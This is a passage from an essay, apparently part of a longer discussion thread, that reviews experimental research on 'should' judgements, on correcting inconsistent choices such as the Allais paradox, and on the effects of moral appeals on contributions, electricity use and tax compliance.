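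Disagreement is a difficulty for Finlay. If the criminal says that they should kill the informer and a detective says that they shouldn't, each may be right about what serves his own end, so they don't contradict each other, but they plainly disagree. Finlay answers that they are in conflict over what to do, and that each uses the unqualified "should" to press his own end on the other. This is close to Stevenson's view of moral argument, except that for Finlay the pressure comes from how people use a factual sentence, not from a special emotive meaning. I think the detective's case is the hardest for any translation of "should" into utility, since he doesn't seem to withdraw his claim when he learns that sparing the informer serves none of the criminal's ends.

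Vladimir Nesov describes a gullible listener who comes to value saving because she believed a false claim that she already did. In both her case and Williams's example, a claim about someone's reasons becomes true because someone made it. But Ana responds to her friend's blame because she respects him, and she could explain why she changed. Nesov's listener couldn't explain her change, because she would think she had wanted to save all along. Her case is the one that best fits cousin_it's talk of manipulation, and it depends on a flaw in how she handles beliefs about herself.

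### How people get from facts to "should"

Hume complained in 1740 that writers on morality slide from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether such a step can be valid. Evans and Elqayam (2018), in *How and why we reason from is to ought*, ask as psychologists whether people take it, and how. Their standard example concerns Tom, who is cooking an Italian dinner for his wedding anniversary. If he uses olive oil from a small town called Fontignani, the dinner will taste better. Should he use it? Most people say yes, and Evans and Elqayam propose that they get there in four steps, mostly without noticing:

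1. The oil will cause the dinner to taste better.
2. A better taste is good, given what Tom wants.
3. So using the oil is good.
4. So Tom should use the oil.

This reverses cousin_it's translation, because people go from something like "A increases the value of U" to "you should do A". To test the steps, the psychologists added facts that were each meant to block one of them. They told some participants that the oil was past its best, which breaks the causal link, or that it would give Tom an allergic reaction, which makes the outcome bad. Others read that intensive farming for the oil harms the environment, which adds a competing norm. Each addition weakened the conclusion that Tom should use the oil.

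People also make the inference when looking back on a mistake. Wilkinson, Elqayam and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Conditionals and Normative Rules*, recruited 78 people online and kept 62 after excluding those who failed an attention check or didn't meet the language criteria. Each read five stories. In one, Martin buys a cheaper oil to cook for his new girlfriend, the pasta comes out greasy, and he says that it would have tasted better with the Fontignani oil. Some participants also learned that producing the oil damages the environment. Everyone then rated how strongly various conclusions followed, from 1 for "definitely does not follow" to 7 for "definitely follows":

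| Conclusion about the act | No competing norm | Competing norm |
|---|---|---|
| He must do it | 4.31 | 2.96 |
| He should do it | 5.55 | 3.80 |
| He may do it | 5.37 | 4.93 |
| He need not do it | 2.93 | 3.54 |
| He should not do it | 2.06 | 3.09 |
| He must not do it | 1.96 | 2.76 |

The competing norm made participants much less inclined to say "should", but they still rated it above "should not". It also lowered their ratings of how likely the person was to do the act in future, from 5.95 to 4.48, and of how much regret he would feel, from 5.61 to 4.44. So when people conclude that someone should have acted differently, they also tend to expect that he will next time. However, they were predicting a character's behaviour, and the experiment didn't test whether people who draw such a conclusion about themselves act on it.

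The translation seems to fit some uses of "should" better than others. In *Utilitarian Moral Judgment Exclusively Coheres with Inference from Is to Ought*, Elqayam, Wilkinson and colleagues (2017) gave people stories in which good consequences conflict with a duty. In one, Ben, an anthropologist, works with a religious sect whose members have scurvy because their beliefs limit how much fruit and vegetables they eat. Participants rated both "Ben should get the sect members to eat more fruit and vegetables" and "Ben should respect the religious beliefs of the sect members". Some also read that the members had a life-threatening allergy to fruit and vegetables, or that Ben's professional code required him to respect their beliefs.

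Among the 95 people analysed in the first experiment, both additions weakened the conclusion that Ben should change the sect's diet. Neither had a clear effect on the conclusion that he should respect their beliefs, but with only 18 to 28 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on these judgements about duty. A second experiment, which broke or weakened the link between diet and recovery, tested the same contrast, and Elqayam and colleagues report the same overall pattern across the two. The contrast is what we would expect if some uses of "should" depend on consequences and others on rules that people already hold.

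A utility function can include anything, so we could make the translation fit the ratings by giving Ben one that puts a high value on respecting people's beliefs. Earlier experiments that Elqayam and colleagues describe are more informative, because people in them were less inclined to conclude that someone should act if the same benefit was available in another way. If "should" meant only that the act increases utility, another way to get the benefit wouldn't matter. People seem to compare the act with its alternatives, as a maximiser would, so "A has a higher expected utility than the other options" is a better translation than cousin_it's wording.

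The stories also make clear what the person is trying to achieve, which real exhortations often leave out. Evans and Elqayam show how much this matters with the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which only about 10% of adults give the answer that standard logic requires. Some psychologists concluded from what most people do that a different theory of good reasoning must apply. Others noted that the few who gave the standard answer tended to be the most able, and concluded that everyone ought to reason like them. Both groups moved from "is" to "ought", but they reached opposite conclusions because they disagreed about whose reasoning to take as the standard.

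Evans and Elqayam suggest that people make these inferences because "should" helps two kinds of thinking work together. People learn slowly from experience, repeating whatever has worked, but they can also imagine the future and put their conclusions into rules. When someone deliberately follows a rule many times, as a learner driver follows an instructor, the behaviour becomes a habit and she no longer needs the rule. Ana might work out in March that she should save in ordinary months, remind herself at the end of April and May, and by the autumn move the money without thinking. This part of the theory would explain why a person might usefully say "I should" to herself when she already knows which act is best, but the experiments on olive oil and scurvy don't test it.

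## Checking whether people correct choices when shown an inconsistency

Suppose Ana's friend shows her two of her own decisions side by side instead of telling her what to do. In February she planned to save in every ordinary month, but in March, an ordinary month, she spent. If the spending was an error by her own standards, she should want to take it back once she sees the conflict. If she stands by both decisions, "maximiser plus error" may be the wrong description of her. Economists have mostly run this test with gambles, because they can prove that certain choices between gambles conflict, whatever the chooser's tastes.

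### The Allais lotteries

The best-known conflict of this kind comes from the French economist Maurice Allais, who published it in 1953. The chooser picks between A and B, and then between C and D:

- A pays $1 million for certain.
- B pays $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89, and nothing with probability 0.01.
- C pays $1 million with probability 0.11, and otherwise nothing.
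- D pays $5 million with probability 0.10, and otherwise nothing.

Many people choose A and D. A guarantees them a fortune, and they don't want to risk ending up with nothing. With C and D they will probably win nothing either way, so they go for the bigger prize. Each choice seems sensible, but no utility function fits both. If u(0), u(1) and u(5) are the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million, choosing A over B means that

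u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.89·u(1) + 0.01·u(0)

and taking 0.89·u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11·u(1) > 0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0)

Choosing D over C means that

0.10·u(5) + 0.90·u(0) > 0.11·u(1) + 0.89·u(0)

and taking 0.89·u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10·u(5) + 0.01·u(0) > 0.11·u(1)

This is the opposite of what the first choice required. Risk aversion can't explain the pair of choices, because the algebra holds whatever the three utilities are.

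Random error doesn't explain the usual pattern either. The difference in expected utility between A and B is the same as between C and D, so under the logit rule, or with trembles, a person has the same chance p of choosing A as of choosing C. She picks A and D with probability p(1 − p), and B and C with probability (1 − p)p. If people had consistent preferences and made only random errors, the two kinds of inconsistency would therefore be equally common. Weber notes in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* that experimenters have found the paradox under many different conditions.

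Leonard Savage, the American statistician who had founded his own version of expected utility theory on explicit axioms, made the usual pair of choices when he first met the problem. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he described what happened when he thought again. His prizes were half as large, but the reasoning is the same. Imagine that a ticket numbered from 1 to 100 decides each gamble:

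| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. One of Savage's axioms, the sure-thing principle, implies that these tickets shouldn't affect the choice. On the remaining eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D, so both choices are between a certain $1 million and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. Savage found that he preferred the certain $1 million, so he stayed with A, switched from D to C, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

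Allais thought there was no error to correct, since a reasonable person may value certainty. Savage was also an unusual subject, because he had written the axiom he was asked to follow.

### Arguing with the subjects

Kenneth MacCrimmon (1968) tried the same thing with business executives. They made their choices, read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory, and discussed them with MacCrimmon for about half an hour before he let them revise their choices. Most of the choices conformed to the principles either from the start or after the discussion. But Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) report in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* that later researchers worried he had steered the executives without meaning to. After half an hour with a specialist in decision theory, the executives could probably guess which answer he thought was right. Economists call it a demand effect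 when subjects do what they believe the experimenter wants.

Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974) replaced the conversation with written arguments for and against the sure-thing principle. Their 29 subjects answered a version of Allais's questions with imaginary money. Those who had broken the principle then read an argument for it like Savage's, those who had obeyed it read an argument against it like Allais's, and everyone chose again. Few people changed their choices, and breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. In a second experiment, subjects read both arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against the principle as more convincing, but most of them obeyed the principle in the Allais problem, so it is hard to tell whether they accepted it.

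A sample of 29 is small, but Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite two larger recent experiments whose results agree with those from that sample. In one of these, 147 people chose for real money, and 60 of them broke the principle at first. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 changed to a consistent pair of choices. But 33 of the 87 who had been consistent broke the principle after reading Allais's argument, so the number of people breaking it went from 60 to 61.

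The violations also became more lopsided. In the second round, 50 people made choices equivalent to A and D, and only 11 made choices equivalent to B and C. If both patterns were mistakes, reflection should have made both rarer. It did make B and C, which nobody defends, much rarer, but it made A and D, which Allais defended, more common.

These numbers also give some idea of how much compliance there might be. More than a third of the consistent people gave up their consistency after reading a short argument against it. So Savage's argument, which persuaded 53% of its readers, might owe a good part of its success to a general tendency to go along with whatever one has just read. But compliance alone wouldn't explain why it persuaded a significantly larger share of its readers than Allais's argument did.

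### Letting people choose the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to take the experimenter's opinion out of it by confronting people with a rule they had chosen themselves. Their main experiment had 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and three stages:

1. Subjects saw general rules for choosing between lotteries, with coloured circles standing for the lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it choose for them or to make the choice themselves. Six of the rules were standard axioms.
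2. They made 33 choices between actual lotteries, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had selected because people often break the axioms on them.
3. Whenever a subject's choices broke a rule she had selected, she saw the rule and the choices together. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

All of these decisions could affect what subjects were paid. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom to measure compliance, since someone who simply follows rules on a screen will change her choices to fit a bad rule as readily as a good one. For example, one of these opposite rules required anyone who preferred A to B and B to C to choose C over A. The test for telling correction from pressure in Ana's case is similar, because pressure makes her save more even in months when she shouldn't.

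Subjects selected the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. Selecting an axiom didn't help them to follow it, though. They violated the axioms they had selected 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those they had not, a difference that could easily be chance. When they saw the conflicts, they resolved them as follows:

| Rule the subject had selected | Conflicts | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
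|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when a question is repeated | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep your favourite when another option disappears | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Don't rank options in a circle | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a change in a prize that both lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Keep your preference when both lotteries are mixed with a third (independence) | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
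| Take the lottery with better chances at every prize level (dominance) | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, subjects changed both the rule and their choices, or changed their choices without removing the conflict. When they removed a conflict with an axiom by changing only the rule or only their choices, they changed their choices 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules. This suggests that subjects weren't all changing their choices just because the screen showed a conflict, although 36% is high enough to suggest that some were.

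The case is much weaker for independence. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated this part of the experiment online with 500 people, who changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with independence and in 31% of conflicts with its opposite. By the test for pressure, these equal rates don't look like correction. People who did worse on the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, were more inclined to side with independence. Those with below-average scores changed their choices in 36% of conflicts and dropped the rule in 17%, compared with 27% and 30% for those with above-average scores. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that such correlations are hard to interpret, but this pattern isn't what one would expect if clearer thinking led people to the axiom.

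Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data rule by rule. The original analysis had counted every conflict separately, although one subject could contribute many, so they calculated the share of violations each person had corrected. By this measure, only two axioms did reliably better than their opposites, the one against ranking in a circle and the one about a disappearing option. Hardly anyone selected the opposite of "choose the same way when a question is repeated", so there were only seven conflicts, too few for the comparison to be likely to show a difference. The negative results for independence and dominance are based on more conflicts, and the online data also support the one for independence.

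Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment with 451 people on the rule about disappearing options. Those who had broken the rule corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference was in the same direction as in the laboratory, where the average for the rule had been 71%. They had changed some of the lotteries, and people online may pay less attention, but a drop that large means the laboratory percentages aren't a stable feature of human beings.

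### Showing the same investment in two ways

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell University students to make imaginary investments for retirement, without showing them any rules. They presented the same investments in several formats. For example, a student might choose between a riskier and a safer plan drawn as a tree of successive chance events, and later between the same plans with the final probabilities already worked out. Of the 237 students who took part in both sessions, 26% initially answered these two versions inconsistently.

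The students then saw pairs of their answers and were asked on screen whether the two situations were different enough for different choices to make sense. Those who thought the choices should match could say which one they preferred. They could also change their minds and keep both choices, or reverse both.

The experimenters also asked the same question about pairs that already matched, to find out whether the question itself made people change their answers. Students revised 46.0% of the mismatched pairs in favour of consistency, but changed only 1.9% of the matching ones, so people don't change their answers whenever someone asks them to reconsider. But students may still have revised the mismatched pairs because, when someone pointed out the mismatch, they thought the experimenter disapproved of it.

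Benjamin and colleagues admit to some hints of that kind. The screen told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" a different one in another, and matching options had the same letters in both formats. When students explained their revisions, only 1% said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, though people don't readily admit to that. About 46% said their first choice had been a mistake, and 38% said answering the questions had changed what they wanted.

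The students went through the procedure twice in each of two sessions, two to four weeks apart. Over the whole experiment, inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4% of those possible to 8.4%, and circular rankings from 38.1% to 5.3%. The students' final choices in the two sessions agreed 72.2% of the time, up from 68.1% for their initial choices, so they seem to have moved a little closer to a stable set of preferences rather than just becoming consistent in a different way each time.

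One kind of inconsistency persisted. Suppose an investor has to decide at the age of 50 whether to play safe with the money she has. According to expected utility theory, her choice shouldn't depend on whether she turned down a guaranteed income at 35. For some students it did, and the rate of such inconsistencies was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Since any pressure in the experiment was towards consistency, these students may care about what they passed up, much as Maurice thought that staying at home was different when he could have gone climbing. But about as many became more cautious as became bolder, which doesn't fit the model of such feelings that Benjamin and colleagues tried.

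They also fitted a varying-preferences model, with random error in each student's aversion to risk. After the students reconsidered their choices, the variance of this error fell by about 70%, so its typical size roughly halved, while the average aversion to risk showed no clear change. We would expect this if reconsidering removed errors without changing their utility functions. However, the model assumes that expected utility theory describes the students' real preferences, so it counts every departure from the theory as error.

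### The same patterns without any risk

In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) looked for errors without asking anyone to revise their choices. Subjects said how much they valued ordinary lotteries, such as a 10% chance of $25, and what Oprea calls "mirrors" of them. The mirror of this lottery pays 10% of $25, or $2.50, for certain, but is described in the same roundabout way. According to Klement's newsletter article *Casting doubt on risk preferences*, 673 volunteers saw 100 boxes of money on a screen. In a lottery, they received the contents of one box at random, whereas in a mirror all the boxes counted towards the payment, so it was known in advance.

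People who distort the probabilities in lotteries in the usual way, or give losses more weight than gains, might be expressing a preference. But a mirror's payoff is certain, so someone who values a $2.50 mirror at $4 has made a mistake, whatever she thinks about risk.

Oprea found the usual patterns in the mirrors too, often just as strongly, and the people who showed them most in mirrors also tended to show them in lotteries. If the cause is the same in both, much of what economists have interpreted as attitudes to risk is difficulty valuing complicated options. Probability weighting would then belong in the error model, as a systematic bias, rather than in the utility function.

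Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, attribute the result to a confusing experiment. They found that 75% of the subjects had made at least one mistake on questions checking that they understood the instructions. The match between lotteries and mirrors came from these subjects, and the data contained five to ten times as many choices of plainly worse options as earlier studies had found. The objection is serious because someone who mistook a mirror for a lottery would value it like a lottery. Her misunderstanding of the instructions would not show whether her valuations of real lotteries were mistaken.

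In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea answered that the finding disappears only if one both drops those subjects and looks at the median. Among the 25% who made no mistakes, the average valuation of the mirrors still shows the pattern, as do statistical tests that don't depend on the average. Both sides could be right about the numbers. For example, if six careful people value the mirror at $2.50 and four value it at $5, the median is $2.50 and the average is $3.50. Some people would then misjudge mirrors even when they understand the instructions, but the typical careful person wouldn't, and her unusual valuations of lotteries would need another explanation.

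The critics also point out on the research blog Data Colada that Oprea's paper doesn't explain how complexity would produce these particular patterns. For now, the experiment gives some reason to suspect error in choices that look like preferences, but it doesn't show how much of the usual behaviour is error.

### How much people correct, and what they keep

Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of conflicts, and Benjamin and colleagues' students resolved 46% of their mismatches. The two figures are close partly by chance, since the designs were very different and the rates online were 31% for independence and 21% for disappearing options. In the laboratory, people were three to four times as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom. Overall, people correct roughly a fifth to a half of their inconsistencies when they first see them, and more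 if they get several chances.

Researchers agree less about what it means when people keep an inconsistency. According to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026), persisting in a choice implies that the person considers it rational, which would count against expected utility as a standard. But people may also persist because they are tired or don't see the conflict. When Nielsen and Rehbeck charged subjects $1 for not using a rule, subjects selected more rules and had more conflicts to review. The share of conflicts they left unresolved rose from 33% for their first to 65% for their last.

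Dominance is a clear case of people not seeing the conflict. 90% of subjects selected it, more than any of the other five axioms, and it is hard to think of a reason for wanting worse chances at every level of prize. Yet subjects left about half of their conflicts with it unresolved. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people struggle to recognise violations of rules that involve mixing lotteries, even when the conflict is on the screen. By contrast, people keep their Allais choices after reading an explanation of exactly what is supposed to be wrong with them, and some adopt those choices after reading a defence of them.

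So "maximiser plus error" describes people fairly well when they rank options in a circle or change their minds because an irrelevant option has gone. But people who still choose A and D after seeing the inconsistency probably aren't maximising expected utility, and an error model will hide this. Suppose someone answers Allais's two questions ten times each and always picks A and D. Under the logit rule, she has the same chance p of picking A as of picking C, so the probability of her answers is p¹⁰ × (1 − p)¹⁰. This is highest when p is 1/2. The best-fitting model therefore describes her as indifferent between the gambles and choosing at random, although she gave the same answers every time.

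For people who correct themselves, the experiments support part of what cousin_it said about words and imperfect maximisers. Showing someone that her choices conflict tells her nothing new about the outside world, but it often changes what she does. A consistent maximiser would have no such conflict. Seeing the conflict doesn't tell someone which choice to change, though. When Ana sees her February plan next to her March spending, she may decide that the plan was the mistake.

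The correction may not last, either. Among Benjamin and colleagues' students, the typical number of inconsistencies fell from six to two by the end of the first session. When the students returned a few weeks later, they had slipped part of the way back, though most of them had new amounts of money to consider and still did better than the first time.

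## Measuring what moral appeals do to behaviour

In the experiments on inconsistent choices, people made decisions about their own money and could give up either of two conflicting choices. Most moral appeals instead recommend a particular act, often one that benefits somebody else, such as a charity or neighbours who are short of electricity. Economists call this moral suasion. Researchers test whether it works by urging some people to act, leaving others alone, and comparing what the two groups do, but finding out why it works is harder.

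How long the effect of an appeal lasts is one clue to why it works. If Ana learns a fact from the appeal, she should keep acting on it until she forgets it or it goes out of date, and hearing it again should add little. If the appeal only catches her attention, the effect should fade and perhaps return with a later reminder. If it changes what she values, the effect should last and also show up in related choices that nobody mentioned. If she acts from fear of disapproval, the effect should depend on who will find out. Several of these explanations can be true at once, though, and most experiments can rule out only one or two.

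### Moral messages in a contribution game

In *Do the Right Thing*, Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014) showed moral messages to students at the University of California, Berkeley. The 320 students sat at separate computers in groups of eight and played twenty rounds of a game. In each round, the computer paired every student with another member of the group and gave each of them 10 points, worth about 83 cents. They could keep the points or put some or all of them into a joint account, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.4 and split evenly between the pair. If both students contributed everything, each would finish the round with 14 points, compared with 10 if neither contributed. But each point contributed returned only 0.7 to the student who gave it and 0.7 to her partner, so a student who cared only about her own earnings would contribute nothing, whatever she expected her partner to do.

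After the tenth round, each group saw one of five messages:

- *Golden rule:* a moral action "treats others the way you would like others to treat you".
- *Utilitarian:* an action is moral if it maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs.
- *Suggestion:* "You could consider allocating all your endowment to the joint account."
- *Self-regarding:* game theory assumes that rational, self-regarding people maximise their own payoffs.
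- *Blank:* no text.

Every message except the blank one ended with the contribution that following it would require, which was 0 points for the self-regarding message and all 10 for the other three. The students knew that the computer had picked their message at random, so they couldn't infer anything from it about how the others had been playing. The message didn't change the payoffs either, so it was nearly pure exhortation.

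| Message | Change in contribution from round 10 to round 11 | Change from the average of rounds 1–10 to the average of rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Golden rule | +3.27 | +0.01 |
| Utilitarian | +2.50 | +0.37 |
| Suggestion | +1.93 | −0.84 |
| Blank | +0.54 | −0.82 |
| Self-regarding | −0.09 | −1.08 |

People usually contribute less as they gain experience of this game, so even a steady average is a gain. The golden rule nearly quadrupled contributions in the next round, from 1.11 points to 4.38. In that round, the plain suggestion, which gave no moral reason, had about half the golden rule's advantage over the blank screen. Over all ten rounds, though, the suggestion made no difference, and both moral messages did significantly better than it. Their effect also faded, and in the last few rounds the students who had seen them weren't contributing significantly more than the others. The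 effect didn't fade because students forgot the message, since 87% of all students could still identify theirs at the end.

Perhaps the students stopped contributing because their partners did. A student whose partner contributes nothing can show her displeasure only by contributing less herself, which also hurts her next partner. In another experiment, with 136 students, Dal Bó and Dal Bó let players pay a quarter of a point to take a whole point away from their partner. The golden rule immediately raised contributions by 3.11 points, and in the last round they were still 1.93 points higher than just before the message. Among students who saw a blank screen instead, contributions were slightly lower in the last round than just before the screen. Students who had seen the golden rule also punished more. So the fading in the original game doesn't show that the students had lost interest in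 the principle. Social consequences probably explain much of its lasting effect when punishment was possible.

The golden rule might also have worked by making students expect more from their partners. Dal Bó and Dal Bó didn't ask the students what they expected, but ran two further experiments that varied what they could reasonably expect:

- 136 students knew that any other member of their group had at most an even chance of having seen the same message. The golden rule now raised contributions by 1.52 points in the next round, less than half as much as when everyone saw it.
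- 132 other students knew for certain that their partner had seen a blank screen, and that this partner didn't know what they had seen. Those who saw the golden rule contributed 2.10 points more than before, compared with 0.26 for those who saw a blank screen themselves.

Expectations therefore matter, but they can't explain the whole effect. Subtracting one figure from another doesn't show how much expectations explain, because the effect was larger when students knew their partner had seen nothing than when they thought the partner might have seen the golden rule. The designs also differed in other ways, including how many rounds were left and how much a point was worth.

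Dal Bó and Dal Bó attribute the remaining effect to a change in preferences. The maximiser-plus-error model allows another explanation. Someone who already values fairness may lose sight of it after ten rounds of counting points, and the message may remind her. Her utility function would then be unchanged, and her earlier low contributions would have been errors. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Some students may also have wanted to please the experimenters. The plain suggestion partly controls for this, but a moral message may put more pressure on people to do what the experimenter seems to want.

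### Repeating an appeal

A game that lasts less than an hour is little evidence of what happens when people hear the same appeal for weeks. Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2018), in *Moral Suasion and Economic Incentives*, studied repeated appeals to 691 households near Kyoto in the summer of 2012 and the following winter. Electricity is expensive to supply when demand peaks, so the researchers wanted households to use less for three hours on the hottest and coldest weekdays.

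In one experiment, researchers randomly assigned 154 households to receive a moral appeal. They told these households at the start that society would need "substantial energy conservation" in the peak hours. At 4 pm on the day before each peak, the households received a text message asking them to "please reduce your electricity usage" during the hours it listed. Another 384 households received a similar message, but also had to pay 65, 85 or 105 cents per unit of electricity in those hours instead of the usual 25. The remaining 153 households received neither. All three groups had smart meters and displays, so these can't explain the differences between the groups.

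There were 15 peak days in the summer and 21 in the winter. The table shows how much less electricity each group used than the households that received no messages:

| Peak days | Appeal, summer | Higher price, summer | Appeal, winter | Higher price, winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 16.9% |
| 4–6 | 3.2% | 18.0% | 2.3% | 18.5% |
| 7–9 | 0.5% | 16.0% | −0.3% | 14.8% |
| 10–12 | 1.5% | 14.3% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
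| 13–15 | 0.3% | 11.9% | 1.1% | 14.8% |
| 16–18 | | | 1.6% | 15.6% |
| 19–21 | | | 1.1% | 15.5% |

At first, the appeal had about half the effect of the higher prices. After three peak days, its effect was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero, though the groups were too small to rule out a lasting reduction of a few per cent. After a break of about three months, the appeal worked as well as it had the first time, then wore off again. Psychologists call this decline habituation. It also occurs in animals, which react strongly to a loud noise at first and then less and less, until a long enough pause restores the reaction.

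New beliefs can't easily explain this pattern. Each text told the household that the next day would be a peak day, but the tenth text was as informative as the first, and households had largely stopped responding by then. They might have learned that nothing bad happened when they ignored the request, which would explain why the response faded but not why it returned in the winter. The results also don't suggest that the appeal made people care more about saving electricity in general. Households that received it showed no clear reduction in use at other times of the day or in the three months after the texts stopped. Households that had paid higher prices instead continued to use less, and in a follow-up survey they reported new habits for using their appliances.

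Attention explains the results best. A new request gets people to think about the air conditioner, and by the fourth or fifth they have stopped noticing. But they might have noticed every text and grown tired of making an effort for others, with their willingness recovering over the autumn. We can't tell which from electricity readings alone. Ito and colleagues also warn that their households had volunteered. Only 1,659 of the 40,710 customers they wrote to did so, and people who volunteer for a study of energy use may be unusually responsive to requests to save it.

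Ito and colleagues cite an experiment by Schwartz and colleagues (2013) in which people cut their electricity use by 2.7% after receiving postcards saying that their use was being observed. The moral appeal had a similar average effect over the whole summer, 3.1%. The effect in Kyoto can't have come from the meters, because every group had them, but the households that received texts may still have felt more closely watched.

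The Kyoto texts sometimes came on consecutive days. If Ana's bank sent a message at the end of every month, the effect would have more time to recover, but nobody has shown that a month is long enough. If it isn't, the bank might do better to write only in the months when the reminder matters most.

### Letters to taxpayers

In January 1995, the Minnesota Department of Revenue sent out two letters, each to about 20,000 taxpayers (Coleman 1996, *The Minnesota Income Tax Compliance Experiment*). One letter explained that taxes pay for schools, health care and snow removal, so that when people don't pay what they owe, "the entire community suffers". The other said that many Minnesotans wrongly believed other people routinely cheated on their taxes, when federal audits showed that filers voluntarily pay 93% of the income tax they owe. The department compared the year-to-year change in each group's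 reported income and taxes with the change in a large group that received no letter.

The letter about the community had no detectable effect. The letter about other taxpayers had no detectable effect on average. Its readers paid $8 less per return than the comparison group, with a standard error of $26, so the data are compatible with anything from roughly $59 less to $43 more. A test that limits the influence of a few enormous incomes by ranking taxpayers by how much their payments changed suggested a small increase. A difference that large would occur by chance about 6 times in 100.

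Stephen Coleman, who directed the experiment, described this as a modest positive effect. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, who had all served on its advisory board, found little evidence in the same experiment that either letter had an overall effect, although some groups of taxpayers seemed to respond (*Do Normative Appeals Affect Tax Compliance?*, 2001). Their more cautious reading seems right for the original data. Coleman did find a clearer increase, averaging $48 in tax, among people who had been owed only a small refund or had owed a moderate amount the year before. But he found this group by searching the results for taxpayers who had responded, which will usually turn up something by chance.

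The best answer to that worry is to repeat the experiment, which the department did in 1996. Coleman (2007) reported the results. The department sent the letter about other taxpayers to half of the original comparison group but not the other, and the final analysis included about 8,500 people from each half. State tax rose by a median of $86 for those who received the letter and $71 for those who did not, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. The letter cost about $1 to send. People who had received it in both years did no better than those who had received it only in the first.

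This is some evidence that new beliefs can change behaviour. A taxpayer who is willing to pay her share if others pay theirs has reason to pay more once she learns that most people are honest. She need not have made any error in choosing to pay less before. If the letter did work by correcting a false belief, that would also explain why sending it twice added nothing. But Coleman acknowledges that some readers may have taken either letter as a hint that an audit was coming, in which case it also acted as a threat.

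To test an explicit threat, the department also told about 1,700 taxpayers that it would closely examine their next returns. Those with low and middle incomes, who make up 97% of taxpayers, paid $41 more on average, weighted to represent the population. High-income taxpayers reacted in mixed ways, with little net effect.

Since then, governments in many countries have run similar trials. Antinyan and Asatryan (2024), in *Nudging for Tax Compliance*, combined about a thousand estimates from up to 71 of them. Without any message, about a quarter of the taxpayers in these trials complied. The effects of the messages were:

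| Message | Increase in the share who comply |
|---|---|
| Simple reminder | 2.7 percentage points |
| Reminder plus a moral appeal | 4.1 percentage points |
| Reminder plus information about audits or penalties | 5.9 percentage points |

So about two-thirds of the effect of a moral letter comes from reminding people that they owe tax. Appeals to fairness, to public services and to what most other people do did not clearly differ in their effects. Messages worked better on people who were already late in paying, as one would expect if many of them had forgotten or put it off. The effects lasted a couple of months on average, which may be all a tax office needs, because a tax payment is often a single act with a deadline.

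The extra 1.4 points for moral content are less certain. In an earlier 2019 version, based on over 40 trials, Antinyan and Asatryan concluded that moral appeals were ineffective on average. They also warn that researchers may have reported trial results selectively, which tends to exaggerate small effects. The meta-analysis compares messages across trials as well as within them, so some of the difference may come from which countries tried which letters.

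Experiments that send both kinds of message to similar people avoid this last problem. Dal Bó and Dal Bó mention one by Apesteguia, Funk and Iriberri in the public libraries of Barcelona. Readers with late books were just as likely to return them after a plain email reminder as after one that also said timely returns matter to the library system. The emails seem to have worked entirely by drawing readers' attention to their late books. Readers presumably already knew that other people might want them.

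A reminder to pay tax does not always correct an error in the maximiser-plus-error model, though. It leaves someone who forgot the deadline and faces a fine better off by her own standards, but not someone who hoped the tax office had forgotten about her. The trials count both cases as successes because they measure whether people paid, not whether they were glad to have paid.

### When urging people backfires

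An appeal can also make people less inclined to do what it recommends. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who feel their freedom to choose is threatened want to restore it, sometimes by doing the opposite of what they are told. He called this reactance. If Ana reacts this way when her friend tells her she must save, she will save less in both ordinary months and emergencies. This counts as pressure under the test for telling correction from pressure, but it works in the opposite direction to the one her friend intended.

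Miller and colleagues (2007), in *Psychological Reactance and Promotional Health Messages*, studied how readers react to the wording of an appeal to exercise. Some versions used controlling language, telling readers what they must or have to do, while others left more room for choice. Some also ended with a postscript reminding readers that the decision was theirs. Controlling language made readers feel that their freedom was threatened, and the postscript reduced that feeling. The study didn't measure whether anyone exercised more or less as a result.

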